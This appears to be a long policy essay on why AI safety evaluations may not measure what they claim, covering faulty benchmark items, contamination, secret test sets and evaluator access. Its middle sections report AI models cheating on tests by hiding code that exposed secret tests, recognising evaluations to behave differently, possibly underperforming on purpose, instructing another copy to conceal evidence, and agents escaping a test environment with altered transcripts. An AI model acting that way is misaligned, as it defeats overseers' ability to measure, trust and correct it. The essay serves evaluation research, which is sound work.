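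Yu and colleagues describe much safety testing as measuring a proxy of a proxy. An abstract idea such as "harmlessness" becomes a set of prompts, and the model's answers become a refusal rate, two steps away from anybody being harmed. One of their remedies is to multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model answers by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic prompts (95.1%), but self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a large sample of real conversations and hateful ones 0.14%. The model would answer about 11 harmful self-harm requests per million queries, compared with 69 hateful ones. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the figures beside them, apparently because the two prevalences are swapped.) The calculation leaves out severity,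 which could easily reverse the order. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

Neither accreditation nor open review reliably catches a test task that doesn't represent the real threat. An accreditor's assessor who watches a laboratory simulate an attack on a test network can see whether staff followed the protocol, but not whether success there predicts success on a real network. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods suit the purpose, so an accreditor could ask for evidence of this if it had assessors who knew how attackers work. Open review brings in more people who might have that knowledge, but the details of how an attacker would proceed are often too sensitive to publish. Public reviewers may therefore have to judge the task without seeing what it is meant to represent.

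### Items that reject correct answers

Even when the task is sensible, individual test items can be wrong. The best-documented cases come from coding and mathematics, because people can establish the correct answer in those fields.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and remove the defective ones. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, which is more checking than most tests get.

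OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for, such as repairs to three faults when it mentioned only one.

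OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't measure the fault rate among the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the full set. If they all rejected correct work, a perfect engineer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI began its audit because it wondered whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

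Some models had also seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a later version of the software that included the required feature. Memorized answers raised scores and partly offset the effect of faulty items, so the total looked more plausible than it was.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

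In eight months, the best score on these tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3%. If every broken task rejected correct answers, even a perfect model could not honestly score above 72.6%, the share of tasks that were sound on the lower count of broken ones. A model scoring 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. This is partly because some faults help models pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete repair pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

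FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, had a more expensive review. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts checked them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also had a random subsample checked a second time and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. But *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

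Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. This is reassuring for a buyer choosing between two models, because errors that affect both about equally don't change their order. It doesn't help a regulator using a threshold, because whether a model meets the threshold depends on its absolute score.

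All three tests had expert review before release, but the reviewers missed most of these faults. A close look at strong models' failures eventually exposed the faults in the coding tests. That kind of inspection requires access to the test items, the model's attempts and the grader's output. A proficiency test wouldn't reveal these faults, but an accreditor could require evaluators to inspect a sample of both failures and passes before reporting any score. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems its model had struggled with, so it had little chance of finding tests that accepted bad work.

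Openness helps most after publication. Outsiders could examine every public task in the two coding sets, but the owner of a mostly private set has to look for its own mistakes. Epoch AI did so and keeps a public list of corrections. One entry in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error in the wording of a sample problem that several models had answered correctly as written.

### How a faulty test can hide a danger

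Suppose that a model can truly solve 90% of the tasks in a test, and that a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 85%. Unknown to the evaluator, 10% of the items reject correct answers. If those items are no harder or easier than the rest, the model's score is:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

The evaluator reports 81%, and the company concludes that the model has not reached the threshold, although the model's real ability is five points above that threshold.

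Good statistics don't correct this error. With 500 items, the usual 95% confidence interval around 81% runs from about 77.6% to 84.4%, so a careful evaluator would report with some confidence that the model was below the threshold. More items of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In a proficiency test, every competent laboratory would also get about 81%, so each would have a z-score near zero.

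A small share of faulty items can cause this mistake. If more than about 4.7% of items were faulty, a model with a true score of 85% would score 81% or lower. Epoch AI's early estimate of the share in FrontierMath was 5%, which it described as comparable to other major machine-learning benchmarks. If more than 15% of items rejected every correct answer, as may have been the case with SWE-bench Verified, no model could reach the threshold honestly.

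Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If a model can solve 80% of tasks but 30% of the items accept anything, it scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3, or 86%, and the company restricts a model that is below the line. More generally, if *r* is the share of items that reject every answer, *a* is the share that accept every answer, and *t* is the model's true success rate on sound items, then:

score = *t*(1 − *r* − *a*) + *a*

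An evaluator who has audited the items can work backwards from the score to estimate *t*, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the audit. If the score is 81% and the auditor thinks that between 5% and 15% of items wrongly reject correct answers, *t* could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Repairing the items and rescoring the saved answers is better than any such correction.

### Too little effort

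Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that larger budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks. AISI also saw this pattern in its simulated network attack.

AISI described a three-tier testing process in its early essay. Quick automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that they have elicited the model's full ability. If they find something worrying, the institute spends one or two weeks testing with hand-built methods, then several weeks working with domain experts and sometimes running human trials. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but if the quick tests miss a problem, nobody will run the better ones. AISI called it an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those of the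 next, and said it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit a model's full ability.

Accreditation is more useful here than it is for faulty items. An assessor can watch the team at work, ask what it tried and abandoned, and compare its best score with what other laboratories got from the same model. An open protocol lets rivals try to beat the published score, if they have access to the same model. Beating it would be very good evidence that the original effort was inadequate. Neither accreditation nor an open protocol can establish that nobody will find a better method later.

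### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, on a set of software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

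The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, rather than solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

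| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it was not a neutral choice.

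Whether cheating should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can do a week of engineering work honestly, a stolen answer is a failure. But scoring it that way can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. If the claim is that a model could get around the controls in a computer system, breaking into the grader is a success, and the kind the evaluator should worry about. The two claims therefore need separate scores.

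METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put the model below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but it is best read as an informed judgement, because most of the evidence came from outside the test METR had set out to run.

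A less careful evaluator could have followed its standard procedure and published only the 11.3-hour result without violating any requirement. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or failure to define its decision rule, and to agree it with the client unless the standard it tests against already contains one. This stops an evaluator from choosing a convenient rule afterwards, but it wouldn't have shown how heavily the result depended on the rule. Openness would have been more useful here if the evaluator had published the transcripts, or at least the results under each reasonable rule, as METR did. Accreditors could require this whenever an evaluator reports a result.

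### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can at least see this kind of cheating in the logs. They also worry that models will notice they are being tested and behave better, or perform worse, than they otherwise would. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching.

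Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. If a later version misbehaves just as often on real tasks but recognises 19 tests out of 20, they will measure 0.25% and may report that the model has become much safer.

For this reason, METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model cheated, and OpenAI told METR of incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Since OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, METR thought the monitoring would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR also credited OpenAI for not training the model to keep its written reasoning free of bad intentions, because such training would have encouraged the model to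 hide them. But METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

This argument should make readers uneasy, because it lets both good and bad behaviour count as grounds for concern. It is not circular, however, because evidence from outside the test can distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to hide bad behaviour. Such evidence includes records of how the model behaves in daily use inside the company, or of how its reasoning changed during training. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't tell the two apart and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

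Bad results are less open to doubt than good ones when a model may have recognized that it was being tested. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such behavior is still misbehavior, even if the model recognized the simulation. A model might act recklessly because it has recognized that nothing is real, and evaluators should check its reasoning for signs of this, but few people would consider that explanation enough to justify releasing it.

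An open protocol may make it easier for a model to recognize a test, since the model can learn from published descriptions what tests look like. An accreditor can check that an evaluator searches transcripts for signs of this recognition and reports how often it finds them, but it can't give the evaluator access to the developer's systems.

### Declare and Justify

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a way to address all these breaks at once. Developers would have to list the assumptions that connect their tests to a claim of safety, defend each one in public where that is safe, and submit the defence to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions about existing models. How defensible these are, in their view, depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting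 on its own.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps defensible, if experts can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that humans don't |
| A model that fails the substitute task can't do the dangerous one | Potentially defensible, with deep knowledge of the attackers | Unclear, because the model may succeed in ways no human would |
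| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps defensible, if evaluators have better access than attackers do | Unclear, because the model may underperform on purpose |

A model's failure at a substitute task, such as a simulated network attack, is evidence of safety only if success in the simulation is necessary for success in a real attack. A criminal who can buy a stolen password doesn't need a model that can get past the early steps of the simulation, so a model that fails there might still help him with the later ones.

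Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions that developers rely on when they use today's tests to predict the next model's abilities. Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors must come first and the gap is long enough for someone to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show either condition rigorously.

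Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions held with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so the rule would halt much frontier development if a government adopted it now. Some readers will see this as the proposal's main merit, while others will object that it imposes a moratorium under the guise of a documentation requirement.

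A regulator could require the list of assumptions and the outside review without stopping development. It would still learn a good deal from an evaluator who had to write "we assume that the model did not recognise this test" and give reasons. But a developer could declare an assumption, justify it poorly and carry on, so the outside reviewers' opinions would need other consequences, such as stricter limits on who may use the model.

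This proposal uses both regimes. Publishing the assumptions lets anyone challenge them, while accreditation could help identify reviewers competent to judge the confidential parts. The STREAM checklist already covers part of this proposal.

### Whether anyone can certify that a model is safe

AISI made its early judgement that the science was too young to certify systems as safe before it changed its name in February 2025. It doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn that view since, so its current position is uncertain. AISI's accounts of the international network's work, published in February and July 2026, still had "open questions" in their titles, and it draws only narrow conclusions in its reports on individual models, so nothing suggests that it now considers the science mature.

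There are several reasons to doubt that AI tests measure what they claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a European Commission review that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including bad incentives and tests that developers can game. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test setting. Stanford AIMS's *AI Measurement Science*, the announcement of an October 2026 research workshop, says that benchmarks usually assume independent samples, stable concepts and passive models, and that modern systems increasingly violate all three assumptions.

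The reply is that an imperfect test can still support a limited claim. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on tasks are not doing so to pursue a very long-term goal. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators should run tests even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. They object only to using those tests to argue that a system is safe.

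These positions differ less than they seem to, because one side is mostly discussing proof of safety and the other evidence of ability. Tests can already show that a model is able to do something dangerous, and a government could act on that today. Showing that a model can't do it takes much more evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs a simulated attack 20 times and the model never succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts in a row, or 30 billion tokens at AISI's budget of 100 million per attempt. Even then, the result would apply only to that network, with those tools and instructions.

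An evaluator could honestly certify a statement of that kind, giving the model version, safeguards, task, budget, number of attempts and result. It could also certify that it followed a named protocol. The British government's plans for the assurance market fit this narrower use. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a commentary on the plans, lists professional credentials for individuals, certification of assurance methods and accreditation of firms. These measures concern the people and methods behind an assessment and would not establish that a model is safe.

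Narrow statements tend to reach buyers without their conditions. Raconteur, a British business publication, notes that some procurement teams initially took AISI's existence as reassurance about the models it tested, though responsibility for how a service behaves stays with the organisation that deploys it. A certification scheme should therefore print the conditions on the certificate and forbid holders to advertise the result without them. It should also bar anyone from using the word "safe" until evaluators can show that low scores predict low harm.

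## Deciding which parts of a test stay secret

OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. But public tasks are also easy to train on, by accident or on purpose, and this is the main objection to open protocols. Researchers call the problem contamination. The model gets information about the answers without using the ability being tested, which raises its score without improving that ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

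A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with Volkswagen, whose software detected the American emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position and adjusted the cars' emission controls accordingly. They suggest that the company could not have written such precise software without knowing the test in detail.

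In biology and cybersecurity, some test items would be dangerous to publish even if no model ever trained on them, because a realistic test of whether a model can help with an attack may contain information useful to an attacker.

### What to publish, part by part

An evaluator doesn't have to make one choice for the whole test.

| Part | What publication gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Readers can judge whether the test bears on their decision | A very specific claim may show attackers which route to harm worries the experts |
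| Method | Experts can criticise it and other teams can use it | Developers can tune models to the format, and models may learn to recognise the test |
| Scoring code | Outsiders can find good answers that it marks wrong | A developer or a model can exploit its weaknesses |
| Items | Outsiders can find faulty or unrepresentative tasks | Contamination and, in some fields, help for attackers |
| Transcripts | Readers can look for cheating and weak elicitation | They reveal the items and may contain a working attack |
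| Results | Buyers and regulators can act on them | Detailed results can show attackers where safeguards fail |

An evaluator can nearly always publish its claim and method in enough detail for an expert to object to them. It can usually publish the scoring code too if it keeps the reference answers in a separate file. In place of hazardous test items, it can publish a harmless example in the same format. Transcripts are the hardest case because the evidence that a model cheated often appears next to the item it cheated on. An evaluator that withholds them can still report how many it read, how it chose them and how many showed cheating.

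Evaluators need a rule about repeated attempts, even when every test item is secret. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best version's result. Suppose 27 equally able versions take a 200-item test, and each has a 50% chance of solving any item. If their errors are independent, the best of the 27 will score about 57% on average through luck alone. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the developer made.

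### How much a leak changes a score

Suppose 30 of a test's 200 items have leaked into a model's training data. The model solves all 30, plus half of the other 170, so its score is:

(30 + 85) / 200 = 57.5%

Without the leak, the model would have scored about 50%, so the leak added about 7.5 points. The usual 95% margin of error on a test of this length is about 7 points, so the leak changed the score by slightly more than chance is likely to. More generally, if *k* is the share of items that leaked and *t* is the model's true success rate, the leak adds *k*(1 − *t*) to the score. Weaker models therefore gain more from the same leak, while a model that could solve 90% of the items without it would gain only 1.5 points. A leak that reaches every model thus also makes them look more alike than they are.

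The owner usually doesn't know which items leaked. If it does, it can drop them and score the other 170, which raises the standard error only from about 3.5 points to 3.8.

The example assumes the worst case, in which a model solves every item it has seen. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure on 2,048 programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out, so an unexposed model could only guess. For each of two models and two kinds of task, Singh trained one version of the model on the facts for half the tasks and another on the facts for the other half, then tested both versions on all the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. If accuracy on the leaked items in the 200-item example rose by 10.7 points, the overall score would rise by only 1.6 points.

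The tasks were artificial, so these sizes may not carry over to a real benchmark. Exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the database layout or programming interface changed but the logic stayed the same. An owner who discovers a leak should therefore write new items, because rewording the old ones will not remove the advantage.

### Which way the error runs

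When a test of dangerous abilities leaks, the model usually looks more dangerous than it is. For this reason, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises readers to treat results on public benchmarks as an upper bound. The advice holds only for contamination, since weak elicitation and items that mark correct answers wrong lower the score. A false alarm can lead to a needless restriction, and if everyone knows that a test has leaked, a developer can also dismiss a real warning as memorisation.

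Leaks are worse in tests of safeguards, because they make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer that trains its safeguards on published attack prompts will block those prompts, and the score will be a poor measure of how well the safeguards block new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, which are models that screen requests for harmful content, and found that all of them did worse on new prompts. The one with the best overall accuracy judged 91.0% of published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. Training on the published prompts is one plausible explanation for the gap, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since about half of them disguised a harmful request as business or research. The sample of new prompts was also small, at 145.

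A developer that wanted its model to stay below a capability threshold could also use a leaked test to train the model to refuse or fail the items it recognised. The low score would then be falsely reassuring. So a regulator should ask what the developer gains from a high or low score before deciding whether a leak is likely to raise or lower the score.

### Secret items under a public method

The most common compromise is to publish the method and keep the test prompts secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate, which tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. It publishes the standard for judging replies and, for each language, offers 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 for the official test. According to the *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as MLCommons needed, and MLCommons then split them into the two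 sets.

Comparing a system's results on the practice and official prompts can suggest whether its developer trained on the practice set. If the prompts were split randomly, a system trained on neither set should do about equally well on both. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, that gap is about five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation unless many of the prompts are near-copies of one another. The developer more likely trained on the practice set.

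Practice tests can leak information in other ways. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses a random half of the full prompt set and the same private grader as the official test. Developers may not publish the results under the MLCommons name, but a developer that took the practice test often enough could still tune its system to how the grader scores responses.

The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, wrote that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model cannot train on a benchmark it has never seen. That is too hopeful. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five routes by which answers reach a model, and holding out the items closes only the direct one. The other four need their own checks:

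- The authors of a secret item may have written it from published documents that the model has read. Evaluators can record their sources and write items that combine several of them.
- A question may ask for a prediction whose outcome became known before the model's training ended. Evaluators can compare the two dates, if the developer gives a reliable one.
- A new item may follow a pattern so common in training data that the model needn't reason about it. Evaluators can change the names and numbers, add irrelevant details, and report how far the score moves.
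- A model may find the answer during the test, on the web or in files that someone left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off the network, clean the environment and read the transcripts.

Even transcripts can be unreliable evidence of the last route of contamination. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately. This kind of contamination happens during a particular run, so a benchmark's owner can't rule it out in advance for everyone who uses the benchmark.

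Few reports cover these routes. Two readers applied the scheme to system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5% fully reported a control against direct leaks, and none addressed all five routes. The readers often disagreed about whether a category applied, so the rates are rough. Angulo and colleagues offer a short form on which an evaluator marks each route as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator that enters "unknown" should say whether nobody could check, nobody checked, or someone knows but won't disclose the answer. A buyer can ask for this form with any score.

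Held-out items also stop being secret from the developer once an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. The owners of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore test commercial models on a "semi-private" set and keep another set fully private. Some developers promise to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify the promise. If the evaluator holds back some items that no model has seen, it can later compare results on those items with results on the exposed ones.

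### Rotating items and confidential reviewers

An owner can also replace some of the items in each round and publish the retired ones. Outsiders can then inspect those items, but only after they have been used to produce results. To keep scores comparable, the owner carries some items over to the next round. If a model's score falls on the full test but stays the same on the carried-over items, the new items are probably harder. If successive models improve only on the carried-over items, those items have probably leaked.

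Some biological and cyber test items will never be safe to publish. The test's owner can ask vetted experts to review these items under a confidentiality agreement. Readers can't check the review directly, but the owner can publish the reviewers' qualifications and conflicts of interest, what they were allowed to see, how many items they rejected, and any dissent.

The owner can also test the reviewers by planting faults. Suppose it hides ten faulty items in the set, and the reviewers catch seven of them along with 14 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 70% of them, so the set had about 20 and about six remain. Planted faults are often cruder than genuine ones, so more than six probably remain.

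### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Developers have secrets too, and they often cite security when they refuse evaluators deeper access. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix of the risks of such access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) developed the matrix through three online workshops between October and December 2025, drawing on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and civil society. Participants commented on drafts between workshops, then reviewed the paper with other specialists in January and February. Google supported the project.

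The matrix covers evaluators outside government and closed models, whose internal parameters (weights) are not public. A risk is High if the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, Medium if the access meaningfully helps, and Low if the access contributes only indirectly. The table below gives five of the matrix's eight columns. The other three cover reconstructing a model from knowledge of how the developer built it, using a model to cause harm, and stolen credentials.

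| Evaluator's access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
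| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A developer that receives a request for access can find the row for that request and choose controls for the risks rated High. If an evaluator asks to read a model's internals, for example, the main risks are theft and accidental exposure, and the paper suggests secure hardware, an environment that blocks exports, and security training. To prevent access from outlasting the test, it suggests credentials that expire automatically.

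Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the ratings should be given no more weight than that. They come from expert judgement, published research and known incidents, many of which did not involve outside evaluation. The paper also describes querying and evaluation data as the lowest-risk kinds of access overall, although configuration is the only row in the matrix without a High rating. Still, the matrix breaks a general worry about security into specific risks that an evaluator can address.

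The paper rates dangers to the developer's model but leaves out leaks of the evaluator's test items. Two of the controls it recommends, logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, make such leaks more likely because they could show the developer the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs to know something that the other has good reason to hide. One of their solutions is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what that side needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

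### Hardware that hides both the test and the model

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer put its model into an enclave and the evaluator put in its test items. First, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there. Each side uploads its secrets only if this matches the fingerprint it expects. Both must approve the code before it runs. The enclave then releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

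In 2024, OpenMined, a privacy software group, tried an early version with Anthropic and UK AISI, using an old public model and five rows of data. The 2026 pilot involved real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on a separate private set.

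Google DeepMind (2026) announced that the method eliminates the compromise between exposing the prompts and handing over the model, but the technical paper, most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, supports a weaker claim. AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of the software, because removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and the check depended on a report that Google's own services signed and verified. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company whose model it was testing, though it had far more protection than a promise not to keep logs would have given.

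The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need many machines. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. An evaluator would also need evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes making secrecy unnecessary by publishing test items in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. The paper mainly calls for researchers to develop such methods, so evaluators can't rely on them yet.

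### Criticising a test that nobody can read

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticising a test. Epoch AI rechecked its mostly private mathematics problems and found far more errors than it had expected, but a less careful owner might never have looked. If a small group writes the items, reviews them and announces the scores, it can gain influence over which models go on sale without showing that its tests are good.

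Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for public scrutiny compelling, but they reply that openness is a matter of degree. An accreditation body could examine evaluators on the public's behalf, and the amount of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the test is. Accreditation works only if the body's assessors read and understand the test items, since otherwise one closed group is vouching for another. Tying secrecy to sensitivity leaves open who decides what is sensitive, and an evaluator has an obvious interest in calling its own mistakes sensitive. Someone other than the evaluator should approve each restriction and set a date for reviewing it. A rival evaluator with access to the items and a contractual right to publish its opinion of them would be a better critic than a reviewer the test's owner chose.

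Developers have a different objection to secrecy, which is that it limits how much they can help evaluators. Anthropic said it could have helped an early outside audit of its model find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can share what it knows about the model without seeing the test. Evaluators may then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they stay independent.

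Outside review of secret tests matters most when they find no danger. A developer has good reason to contest a finding of danger and will press for the evidence, but it has little reason to question a reassuring result, so a bad test can go unchallenged for years. A regulator that relies on secret test items should therefore have independent experts examine them before it accepts such a result.

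## Paying evaluators and giving them access

Developers usually decide what an evaluator gets to see, so they can affect a test's result without changing the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026, SecureBio asked two versions of the model to design genetic sequences that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused, but a version without trained refusals set a new high score and reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) does, however, describe the method as inconvenient for a criminal. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it would have learned nothing from this task about what the model could do for someone who got round its refusals.

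OpenAI was fairly generous on that occasion. It also switched off its biological content filters and left SecureBio free to choose its methods. But it could have decided otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

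### The terms to check

| Term | What to find out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the evaluator, and who can replace it | A developer can avoid evaluators that have criticised it |
| Payment | Who pays, whether the fee depends on the findings, and how much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer | An evaluator may soften a finding to keep a client |
| Time | Days agreed, days received, and how long before release | A short test can miss abilities that take effort to draw out |
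| Model versions | Which checkpoints, with which safeguards and tools | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Staff and documents | Whom the evaluator may question and what it may read | The evaluator may have to accept the company's account of itself |
| Editorial control | Who writes the conclusions, and who can remove material on what grounds | A company can cut bad news as a trade secret |
| Conflicts of interest | Jobs, shares, family ties and job offers, past and present | An evaluator may gain from a good result |

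The developer usually makes the selection. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of a developer's internal teams, for use "where appropriate". A developer that decides when an outside test is appropriate can decide that a particular model doesn't need one.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship" with those companies. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. This disclosure helps, but an evaluator that offends a developer could still lose access to the next model and be left with little to evaluate.

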